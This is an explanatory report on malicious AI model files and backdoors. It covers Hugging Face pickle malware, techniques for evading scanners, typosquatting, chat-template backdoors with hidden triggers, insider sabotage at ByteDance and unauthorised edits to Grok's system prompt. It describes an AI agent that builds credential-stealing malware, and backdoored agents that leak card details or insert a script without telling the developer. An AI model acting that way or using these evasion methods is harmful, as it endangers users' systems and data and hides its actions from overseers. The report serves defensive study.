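In 2024 JFrog was scanning new models on Hugging Face several times a day, and it reported about 100 malicious ones in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. The title uses "backdoor" in its much older sense of remote access to a computer, not a trigger in a model's input.

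About 95% of the models were in PyTorch format and the rest in Keras, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Around half could hijack objects on the user's device. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's server and run whatever commands the server sends. Attackers like this method because firewalls usually block incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones.

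JFrog said it had excluded false alarms and counted only real, harmful payloads. But in the same post it wrote that most "malicious" payloads were attempts to show that code could be run, made by researchers or by bug-bounty hunters, who are rewarded for finding security flaws. One such file opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own researchers had uploaded another to show that they could get past Hugging Face's scan. Because these files were working demonstrations, the figure of 100 is mainly evidence that the method works and is weak evidence of how many criminals were using it.

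JFrog's most worrying find was goober2, a model uploaded by a new user called baller423. It opened a reverse shell to a real internet address, which went beyond what a demonstration needs. But the address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy from another account carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog concluded that the makers might be researchers who had broken their profession's rule against publishing working attacks.

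JFrog set up a honeypot, an isolated computer stocked with fake secrets, and let it connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent any commands, and the connection ended after a day. This is consistent with a researcher's test, but a criminal who recognised the trap would have behaved the same way.

Users complained on Hugging Face that another model from the second account contained a dangerous payload, and Hugging Face blocked the model. JFrog took the complaints to mean that the model had harmed those users, but the users could instead have found the payload by reading the code or seeing a scanner's warning before opening the file.

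### Scanner warnings and false alarms

Later totals are much larger. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. About 1.3% of the models were therefore affected, with an average of nearly seven issues per affected model.

Issues of this kind are often just code that an attacker could misuse. Many pickle scanners look for the names of risky functions without checking how the file uses them. One such function, getattr, looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but ordinary image-recognition models use it to find their own components. JFrog checked every model on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and found that more than 96% were false alarms.

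Keras models had a similar problem. Scanners had marked more than 28,000 models as suspicious, and JFrog says the scanners flagged any model with a Lambda layer, regardless of the code inside. One legitimate model marked as suspicious had three million downloads a month. People who see such warnings on models they use every day will probably learn to ignore them.

JFrog was launching a rival scanner when it published these figures, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad. Hugging Face, which displays the results of several scanners, agrees in *Third-party scanner* that code inside a model's weights is not always malicious. The 96% figure applies only to pickle warnings, so it can't be used to estimate how many of Protect AI's 51,700 models were dangerous. It does mean that there may be many times more warnings than malicious files, and some of those files will be tests. Düzgün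 (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports only five malicious models from a scan of 3.27 million repositories.

Academic researchers have also tried to measure the problem. *Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced MalHug, a system for detecting what the paper terms "malicious code poisoning attacks." The number of files carrying malicious code does not measure how often people tamper with what a model has learned.

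### Two models that the scanner missed

Scanners also miss dangerous files. In January 2025 ReversingLabs reported two PyTorch models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells but carried no "unsafe" warning. The company named the technique nullifAI.

Hugging Face checked pickle files with Picklescan, which had two weaknesses here. PyTorch normally packs its files in the ZIP format, but whoever made these models used 7z instead, which probably kept Picklescan from examining them. The pickle data inside was also broken. It began with the malicious instructions and became unreadable soon after them.

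ReversingLabs tested the effect of the broken data with its own harmless files, which only wrote a short text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact version. It tried to check the whole file before judging it, so with the broken version it reported an error and gave no warning about the dangerous function. Python ran each instruction as soon as it was read, so when the researchers loaded the broken file, it wrote the text before stopping with an error.

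Picklescan also relied on a list of forbidden functions, and researchers at another security company, Checkmarx, had found functions that could run code and weren't on the list. Weights-only loading avoids this weakness because it lists what a file may do, so an attacker gains nothing by finding a function the defenders forgot.

The nullifAI models were less dangerous to ordinary users than their evasion of the scanner suggests. PyTorch's standard loading function can't open a 7z file, so a victim would have had to unpack the model some other way first. The models also did not imitate a popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reported that one was called "ballr7", similar to the names in JFrog's earlier report, and that there were signs of researchers behind them. It also estimated from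 screenshots that the two models had been online for more than eight months.

Hugging Face removed the malicious model files within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. Nobody has identified a victim.

### A fake Qwen2 without a model inside

A malicious file that appeared in March 2026 worked with PyTorch's ordinary loading function. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose configuration file listed a version of Alibaba's Qwen2, but which contained no weights. The supposed model was a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. Weights for the listed design would take up about 300 megabytes.

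The uploader saved the file in an old PyTorch format that scanners did not read properly. Hugging Face's scanners either reported no issue or had not yet finished, although the malicious command was in plain text. Comparing the file's size with the size expected for the claimed design would have exposed the fake.

By the time the researchers reported the model, people or programs had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Hugging Face then removed it. The report names no victim. An up-to-date copy of PyTorch with default settings should have blocked the code, so the people most at risk were those with old software or with the protection turned off.

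The report presents this as the first confirmed use of the old-format trick against a real platform, but doesn't establish the uploader's motive. The uploader's organisation was called "LQCTestingSpace", and the repository's name, "lqc_model", would not have attracted anyone searching for Qwen2. The uploader also revised the files repeatedly over two days. The report interprets this as an attacker improving a payload, but a researcher testing a scanner could have left the same traces.

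About five weeks later, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a similar puzzle. The repository's name included the word "test", but when Ali loaded its files in a controlled environment, they collected information about the computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the model as unsafe but still let people download it, a policy JFrog had described in 2024. The policy lets researchers share examples, but it leaves the decision to download to users, who have seen many false warnings.

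### Look-alike names

Attackers can also imitate the name of a trusted model, as Mithril did with "EleuterAI". In June 2025, researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large study of this practice on Hugging Face. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes.

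The researchers reported suspicious and harmful characteristics in only 10.4% of the 1,574 models, or about 164. They also found 302 organisations with look-alike names, of which 4.8%, or about 15, showed explicit malicious intent. There were 625 look-alike datasets, and a sample suggested that 42.2% were deliberate impersonations. Impersonation can have motives other than spreading malware, though, such as attracting attention to one's own work.

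Model names are a poor guide to intent because people who adapt a model usually keep most of its name and add a few characters for the size, version or training method. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that such small changes are normal in model names but a warning sign in the names of software packages. A detector designed for packages would therefore miss some impersonators.

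Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported that somebody had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word into a repository that delivered an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data. HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May 2026, when it was among the top trending ones on Hugging Face, with more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated both figures to make the repository look trustworthy.

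This was an observed attack, since a researcher would have no need to steal passwords or fake popularity. The attacker probably inflated the download count of 244,000 as part of the deception, so it is not a reliable count of victims.

### Fake test models that mined cryptocurrency

The best evidence of criminals profiting from malicious model files comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises Pluto Security's findings.

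The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2. They targeted owners of servers with graphics cards, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency, who ran models through the programs Xinference and GPUStack. The attacker put malicious code in the Python files supplied with the models, without using pickle or a software flaw. The code ran before any model loaded if the user had turned on trust_remote_code.

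The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a mining program, disguised it as a normal Linux process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also deleted other people's mining programs so that they wouldn't compete for the hardware. Some versions opened a reverse shell as well.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, the walled-off environment in which many companies run untrusted software, and take over the server itself.

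Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog had checked qwen2-tiny without finding the threat. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the threat was a new Python script whose purpose was clear only from what it did. It resembled an ordinary software package more than a model, and using safetensors would not have stopped it.

The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, including 28,412 for qwen2-tiny by 28 October. Pluto Security warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The payments support this, since the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a currency called Pearl, or roughly 16 cents per download, so most downloads probably earned nothing.

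However, the researchers saw nine victims' machines, apparently from a single computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Pluto Security attributes the campaign to an unidentified Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, based on comments in the code, the use of Alibaba's cloud servers and the hours of activity. Hugging Face had blocked the main model by the time Antipov wrote, but a copy from another account was still available.

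### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that JFrog found on 24 November 2026, in which an AI agent appears to have done most of the work. The agent, ARTEX, is a program for carrying out cyberattacks, and in this campaign it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It published a fake version of Meta's open language model Llama, with code that stole credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems.

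The agent had put the same code in Python files, for users who had turned on trust_remote_code, and in two pickle files. When the code ran, it collected keys from the computer and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. This attracts less attention than sending stolen data to an unknown server, because a company that downloads models already allows connections to Hugging Face.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on the same machine where it had made it. The test published the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list. JFrog learned from this data that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of computers for relaying internet traffic.

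Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake model with a name based on that of Mistral, a French AI company. It had no weights and no pickle files, so pickle scanners had nothing to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The settings its code searched for suggest that the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Two were the fake models, nine were malformed repositories the agent used to probe another piece of loading software, and two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim. It did not identify the person directing the agent, so the campaign could be a crime or a badly supervised security exercise. The phishing server and the relay pool make a crime more likely.

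The agent's mistake made the campaign easy to investigate. A more careful operator would have run the test with fake keys. The agent changed its method within hours of the first upload. If attackers can produce new versions that quickly, a scanner that recognises only earlier ones will offer little protection.

### Why these attackers left the weights alone

The people behind these files wanted access to users' computers, and none of the reports describes a change in how a working model answered questions. The March 2026 fake, the fake Mistral model and qwen2-tiny had no weights to change. Rapid7 describes pickle files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a machine. Criminals used this kind of malware long before model hubs existed, and the model files are only a way to deliver it.

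Hiding malware in a model file is a much easier way to make money than poisoning the weights. A backdoored model makes money only if a company adopts it and the trigger then appears, whereas malware can run the first time someone loads the file. Even a cautious engineer may load it just to try out the model. The engineer's computer is also an attractive target because such machines often have expensive graphics cards and keys to cloud services.

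Testing a model's answers is useful against altered weights, but malware in a model file does its harm before the first answer. Users are better protected if they open unfamiliar models on an isolated machine with no passwords or internet access. ThreatRoundup also recommends reading any Python files before allowing them to run, and letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

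A malicious file could still be the first step towards changing somebody else's model. HiddenLayer demonstrated this in 2024 against a bot that converted pickle models to safetensors and offered the new files to the models' owners. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot. An attacker doing the same could have replaced the weights of any model whose owner trusted the bot's proposed changes. Stolen Hugging Face keys could give an attacker similar access, but none of the thefts described here is known to have led to an altered model.

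## Hidden triggers in chat templates: the November 2026 cases

In November 2026, two accounts on Hugging Face offered language models with hidden instructions. The attackers put these instructions in the chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the text a model reads, so they did not need to change the weights. Security researchers had described the method 16 months earlier.

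### How a GGUF file is laid out

People who run a language model on their own computer often download it as a GGUF file, which holds everything the model needs. Makers of open models usually publish full-size weights, which volunteers then convert to GGUF, storing each number less precisely to make the file much smaller. Many users therefore get their copy from a stranger rather than the model's maker.

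A GGUF file has four parts, in this order:

1. A header gives the version of the format and the number of entries in the next two parts.
2. The metadata holds named settings, including the model's design, its vocabulary and its chat template.
3. A table lists each block of weights with its shape, number type and position.
4. The weights themselves fill the rest of the file.

The loading program reads the blocks at the listed positions and ignores anything after the last one. As Düzgün explains, an attacker can add a whole program there without affecting how the model runs. A scanner can detect the addition by comparing the file's length with the table. If the last block ends at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file is 5,012,000,000 bytes long, 12 million bytes are unaccounted for. Safetensors, the safer format described earlier, prevents this because its loader rejects any file longer than its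 list of blocks requires.

The chat template is ordinary text in the metadata, and anyone can replace it with standard editing tools. A model processes a conversation as one continuous text, so the template inserts markers that the model was trained to recognise, showing where each message begins and who wrote it. Most templates use Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops, because they also have to handle tools, images and other features. The same conditions let a template check what the user has typed.

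### A harmless template with a trigger

Suppose somebody publishes a cooking assistant with a template that does the following.

1. If the user's latest message contains the word "picnic", write the system instruction "Recommend pineapple."
2. Write the operator's own instructions.
3. Write each message in the conversation, with a marker for its author.
4. Write the marker that tells the model to begin its answer.

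A normal template carries out only the last three steps. The first one creates a backdoor with "picnic" as its trigger.

| The user asks | Text the template adds | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| What should I cook tonight? | None | An ordinary answer |
| What should I bring to a picnic? | "Recommend pineapple." | An answer that recommends pineapple |

The added instruction never appears in the chat window. The model treats it as a system instruction, the kind operators use to set rules, which the model is trained to prioritize.

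Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, write the change as

T′(m) = π + T(m) if the latest user message contains τ, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the clean template, T′ is the altered one, τ is the trigger and π is the hidden instruction. Without the trigger, both templates produce exactly the same text. Backdoors in weights are rarely this well hidden, because the training that plants them can slightly change other answers too.

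A different security problem in 2024 allowed malicious templates to run code on the user's computer through llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models. JFrog notes that version 0.2.72 and later prevent this. The fix does not stop templates from adding text, which is their normal function.

### Pillar Security's warning

Pillar Security warned about hidden instructions in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that inserted a malicious script when a user asked for web-page code, but answered other requests normally.

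The post also pointed out a weakness in Hugging Face's website. A repository often holds the same model in several sizes, but the site shows the template from only the first file. An attacker can put a clean template in the first file and a poisoned one in the file people are likely to download.

Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and choosing trusted models. However, LM Studio's own model browser didn't show templates.

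### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and researchers from Pillar and Fujitsu then tested the method on 18 open models from seven families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with a clean template and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger phrase, to see whether the phrase or the poisoned template had any effect on its own.

In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of the four conditions. In the other, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the instruction told the model to include a web address that an attacker might control. The researchers tried showing the address openly, hiding it in a comment that a web page would not display, and encoding it.

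| What the researchers measured | Clean template, no trigger | Poisoned template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 90% | 15% |
| Answers with the address shown openly | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the address encoded | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were believable. For example, a triggered model gave the answer "a doctor" instead of "a priest" when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become.

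With only the trigger or only the poisoned template, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on average, and no model gave the planted address. The change in accuracy seems to come mainly from the trigger phrase. In the three models for which Fogel and colleagues give separate figures, adding the phrase to a clean model changed accuracy on the main test software by 1.0 to 2.8 points, while the poisoned template without the phrase changed it by 0.2 points or less.

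Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the triggered questions correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, but acknowledge that their tests don't establish the cause.

The paper's summary mentions 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, but the team ran only three of the models on all four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). With the trigger present, those three answered 2% to 10% of the factual questions correctly on every engine. The other models would probably behave similarly, since all four engines apply the template before the model receives any input.

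*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which the template adds its hidden instruction to every conversation.

### Tests on agents

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task in a mock online store. The trigger was the text "Card Number" and "CVV", which the agent would see on any checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the invented customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout.

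In another test, the trigger "make it production ready" caused a coding agent to add a script from an outside address to the web page it was building. The agent did not mention the script in its explanation to the developer.

Larger tests gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered attempts, but Qwen3-8B did so in only 19%. It often focused on the user's request and missed the hidden one, or reached its output limit before acting. On a second benchmark, the rates were 83%, 34% and 16%. The 34% overstates the backdoor's effect, because that model chose the attacker's tool 17% of the time even with a clean template and no trigger.

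Most of this work consisted of laboratory experiments. The researchers also showed that a poisoned template could get onto a real hub by uploading several poisoned files to Hugging Face, where the security scans raised no warning. They then removed the files.

### Searches before November

*Trust at Inference Time*, by Hodgkinson of the data-analysis company Splunk, searched for poisoned templates in about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found none and called the risk plausible but unexploited.

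That negative result is weaker than the size of the search suggests. Hodgkinson reduced the data to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates for the same month. The filtering could have removed a rare poisoned template.

A separate audit, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. Its scanner, *c4nary*, looks for templates that inject instructions, react to what the user types or suppress refusals. The maker of an "uncensored" model may suppress refusals openly, so the 24 may include templates not meant to harm the user.

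### Malspark's scan of 26 November

Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them had GGUF files. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

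Malspark found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The rate per GGUF repository is

5 / 226,310 ≈ 0.000022, or about 1 in 45,000

Three of the five models were identical copies from one account, so this rate counts malicious repositories, not attackers. It also isn't the chance that a given download is malicious, because some models are downloaded far more than others. *Canary*'s count would give a rate of about 1 in 7,700, which shows how much the rate depends on what a scanner classifies as malicious.

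The two accounts advertised all five models as "uncensored" or "abliterated", the kind of altered model that many people already download from strangers.

### A hidden program and a template armed later

The larger campaign came from a new account called Mir2k. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected companies to release. It uploaded working models to the other two on 22 and 24 November. These models had clean templates but contained a Windows program hidden after the weights.

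On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a particular command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. About nine hours later, Mir2k revised the templates so that the command would search more of the user's folders for the file.

The hidden program was a remote access trojan. It could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency, and it targeted two cryptocurrency wallets. This was an observed attack, since a researcher testing a template would not need such a program.

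The delay gave the models a few days to collect downloads while their templates looked normal. But those early copies were less dangerous because they contained the program without the instruction to launch it. Even with the new template, the program could infect a computer only if the user ran an unexplained command that appeared at the top of every answer, including answers about cooking or history.

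Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the files. One of the models contained a compressed program, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise, and the other had about half a megabyte of filler after the program. The files' size may also have helped them avoid detection. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One Mir2k model had nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

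### Hidden orders for coding agents

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and aimed them at people who work in security. When the user's latest message contained "What is", their template added a false system instruction that any agent able to run commands must download a script and run it in a hidden window.

Most users would eventually set off such a common trigger. It also made the template easier to catch, because a tester might use the phrase in the first few questions.

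The attack could work only if the model followed the instructions and the agent had permission to run commands. Nobody has published a success rate. The nearest evidence is Qwen3-8B's 19% on AgentDojo, but timdedid's model was much smaller, with 1.7 billion weights. The smaller model might have failed to produce a working command, though AgentDojo's tasks were different and often more complicated.

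Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The script was on a WordPress site that had apparently been hacked, and the instruction to hide the window suggests a criminal aim. But the evidence of intent is weaker than for Mir2k, because researchers could examine Mir2k's program.

### Takedown, downloads and the copy on Ollama

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. The download count had kept rising in the meantime, and Faisal reports a total of 2,807 on 28 November.

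On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of timdedid's model still available on Ollama, a service that also distributes models, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of a malicious file in Malspark's report, confirming that it was the same file. Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere, including those already on users' computers.

Malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but its report explains that the number of downloads isn't the number of people affected. Many of those who downloaded a Mir2k model may have received the clean template or ignored the command. Faisal calls 2,428 an upper limit on the number of people affected, but the true number could be higher because downloads continued after that count, the Ollama copy had its own users, and a company can download a model once and share it with its whole staff. No public report confirms that any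 computer was infected.

### What the scan could not see

The scan covered one hub on one day, so it could not count private repositories, later uploads or models that Hugging Face had already removed. Timing mattered especially for Mir2k, because a scan of templates alone on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with either model. Comparing each file's length with its table could still have exposed the hidden program.

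A more careful attacker could also disguise the template. Fogel and colleagues point out that ordinary Jinja code can encode the trigger or spread the condition over several places, which would defeat a scanner that looks for familiar patterns. A reader can easily recognise an instruction to run a hidden script as malicious, but an instruction to recommend a certain company's software would be harder to judge because operators legitimately write instructions like that.

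The scan did not search for backdoors in weights either, so it would have missed an edited model such as PoisonGPT. The five models with malicious templates could also have had altered weights, which Malspark's method would not reveal. The result also excludes most malware in pickle files, which needs a different kind of scanner.

### Whether a poisoned template is a backdoor

The timdedid models meet the definition of a backdoor because they received the hidden instruction only after a message containing "What is". Mir2k's models are malicious model files rather than backdoors, because their template, which helps launch the malware, acted on every message.

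In both cases, the attackers supplied text through the template at the time of use, and the model followed it as it would follow an operator's instructions. The template did not change the model's weights, so neither case is data poisoning or model poisoning by the definitions used here. "Template backdoor" is a reasonable name for timdedid's method, as long as nobody takes it as evidence of tampered weights.

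A backdoor in the chat template can look the same as one in the weights. A tester who finds a suspicious trigger can tell them apart by running the same weights with the official template. If the behaviour disappears, the template caused it, and if it continues, the weights are the more likely cause.

A user can remove a template backdoor completely by replacing the template, without retraining the model. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a file's template with the one from the model's maker and shows every changed line. Organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so someone still has to read the changed lines to judge whether they are malicious. In Mir2k's case, replacing the template stops the model from printing the command but leaves the trojan in the file. Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, removes both the malicious template and the trojan by rebuilding the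 file around the same weights.

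## Insiders, stolen credentials and compromised training software

The two accounts behind the November 2026 templates, like the ordinary users who spread malware on Hugging Face, could change only files they had uploaded themselves. An employee may be able to change a company's official model, its training code or the instructions it receives when people use it. An outsider can get similar access by stealing an employee's credentials or tampering with software that the company installs. People with such access have disrupted training, rewritten a chatbot's instructions and stolen passwords, but there is no publicly documented case of one of them planting a backdoor in a model's weights.

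### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for sabotaging colleagues' work. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said that the intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project in its commercial technology team, but that this had not affected its commercial products or its large models. Social media posts had claimed that he disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, according to the South China Morning Post. ByteDance called such claims "seriously exaggerated".

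The intern was Tian Keyu, then a student at Peking University. He gave his version of events in a podcast on 12 October 2026, and within 13 hours five named former colleagues published a long statement contradicting it. The table compares these two accounts with an internal notice that ByteDance issued in November 2024.

| Account | When | What Tian did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice | June and July 2024 | Wrote and altered code to attack the training of the team's research projects | He was unhappy with how the team shared its resources |
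| Tian | About five times in some ten days | Used a program to stop or freeze one other intern's jobs | That intern was taking computing power from others |
| Five former colleagues | March to July 2024 | Altered shared training software and files, damaging two projects | They reject his explanation |

The two projects were LlamaGen, an image generator, and Goku, a video generator. According to an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the colleagues say Tian first added noise to the weights of LlamaGen's text encoder, the model that turns captions into numbers for the image generator. They say he later altered the software used to train Goku.

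In its simplest form, a training step changes each weight w as follows:

w ← w − ηg

Here g is the slope of the error and η is the step size. The colleagues allege that Tian made the software move weights in the direction that increases the error, and that he doubled the step size while the logs still showed normal values. Doubling the step size can be enough to ruin a training run. For example, if the error is w², then g = 2w, and each step multiplies w by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.6 the multiplier is −0.2, so w quickly approaches 0, where the error is smallest. Doubling η to 1.2 makes the multiplier −1.4, and the error grows at every step.

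Other alleged changes made the faults hard to trace. Training programs usually shuffle their data in a reproducible order so that engineers can repeat a failed run exactly. The colleagues say Tian made the order depend on the current time, so nobody could repeat the failure. They also say he occasionally made one machine fall out of step with the others, which froze the whole job.

Engineers could reasonably have blamed such failures on hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and hardware caused most of them. Huxiu reports that Goku's team took turns investigating its interruptions for months.

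### Disruption, not a hidden trigger

The reported aim was to disrupt colleagues' training. The colleagues allege that Tian left a "backdoor" on a shared disk, meaning a hidden way to send commands to computers, but nobody has accused him of planting a backdoor in a model. The Chinese press usually calls the affair "poisoning", a word Tian rejects. If the claim about the text encoder is true, that part was model poisoning, because it changed weights that other people then used, while the rest was sabotage of training software.

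Someone with the access the colleagues describe could have tried a less visible attack, such as adding examples with a trigger to the training data or replacing a saved copy of a model. ByteDance's statement suggests that this access did not extend to its large models. Both projects led to published papers, LlamaGen's in June 2024 and Goku's in February 2025, so the main loss was probably time and computing power.

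Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which gives it a particular malicious behaviour. He considers sabotage somewhat easier to detect because developers track a model's error and save copies during training. Noise added to the weights should show up as a sudden rise in error. The colleagues' account suggests that noticing a problem can be much easier than finding its cause. They describe noise in a separate encoder, so a check on the model being trained would have shown poor results but not which file had been altered.

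### The lawsuit and the disputed evidence

ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university. An insider told iFeng that the company sued because Tian repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. A Beijing court accepted the case in November 2024. ByteDance asked for a public apology and 8 million yuan in damages, about $1.1 million according to Insurance Journal (2024).

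A court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and reported in iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026. The award is about 6% of what ByteDance asked for, but its size doesn't show whether the sabotage lasted ten days or nearly five months.

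iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the online profiles of three of the people who signed the colleagues' statement. All three had been interns at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. This supports their claim to have been there, but doesn't authenticate the files they say they found in Tian's directory. Only ByteDance and the court are likely to have the original logs.

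Z Finance, a Chinese business publication, points out two problems with Tian's explanation. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 processors and was attacked before anyone had a monopoly on computing power. Making a colleague's training run fail slowly also wastes processors without freeing them for others. Both points depend on the colleagues' account being accurate, and Tian had not publicly answered their technical claims when the article appeared.

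In August 2026 Sina reported the end of another insider case, which it called Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, who worked in a company's AI short-drama department, to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. He also had to pay the company about 204,000 yuan, less than half the damages awarded against Tian in ByteDance's civil suit.

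### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

An insider can change a model's behavior without altering its training. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, at about 3:15 that morning, California time. By xAI's account, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever added it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

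It was the second such case in three months. In February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking for approval. The company removed the instruction after users complained.

In both cases, the weights stayed the same. A new prompt takes effect as soon as the operator installs it, whereas changing the weights usually means training the model and releasing the new version. The poisoned chat templates worked similarly but affected only people who downloaded certain files, while one edit at xAI changed the replies of a bot that anyone on X could use.

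The May edit was also easy to notice because it affected answers on all kinds of subjects. An insider could instead have told Grok to favour one company's products, or to act differently only when a certain name appeared. The second instruction would be a backdoor made entirely of text. Outsiders might never discover it, but the company could remove it in minutes once someone found it.

These explanations come from xAI alone. It did not name the person responsible for the May change or give a motive, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was an attack or whether the person acted alone. A company also has an obvious reason to blame one employee for an embarrassing instruction. Publishing the prompts helps somewhat, but readers still have to trust that the published text is the text in use.

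xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on an update to the code around the model that made the bot prone to echoing users' extremist posts for 16 hours. The incident doesn't belong with these two cases because xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised.

### Exposed keys to well-known models

Outsiders can sometimes get an insider's access by finding a token that a developer accidentally left in public code. Programs that upload or download files on Hugging Face identify themselves with a token, a long string that works like a password.

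In late 2023 the company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens. It found 1,681 that still worked, for accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 let the holder change files as well as read them, and 77 of those gave this access to an organisation's repositories. The organisation accounts that could be changed included those behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, models with millions of downloads.

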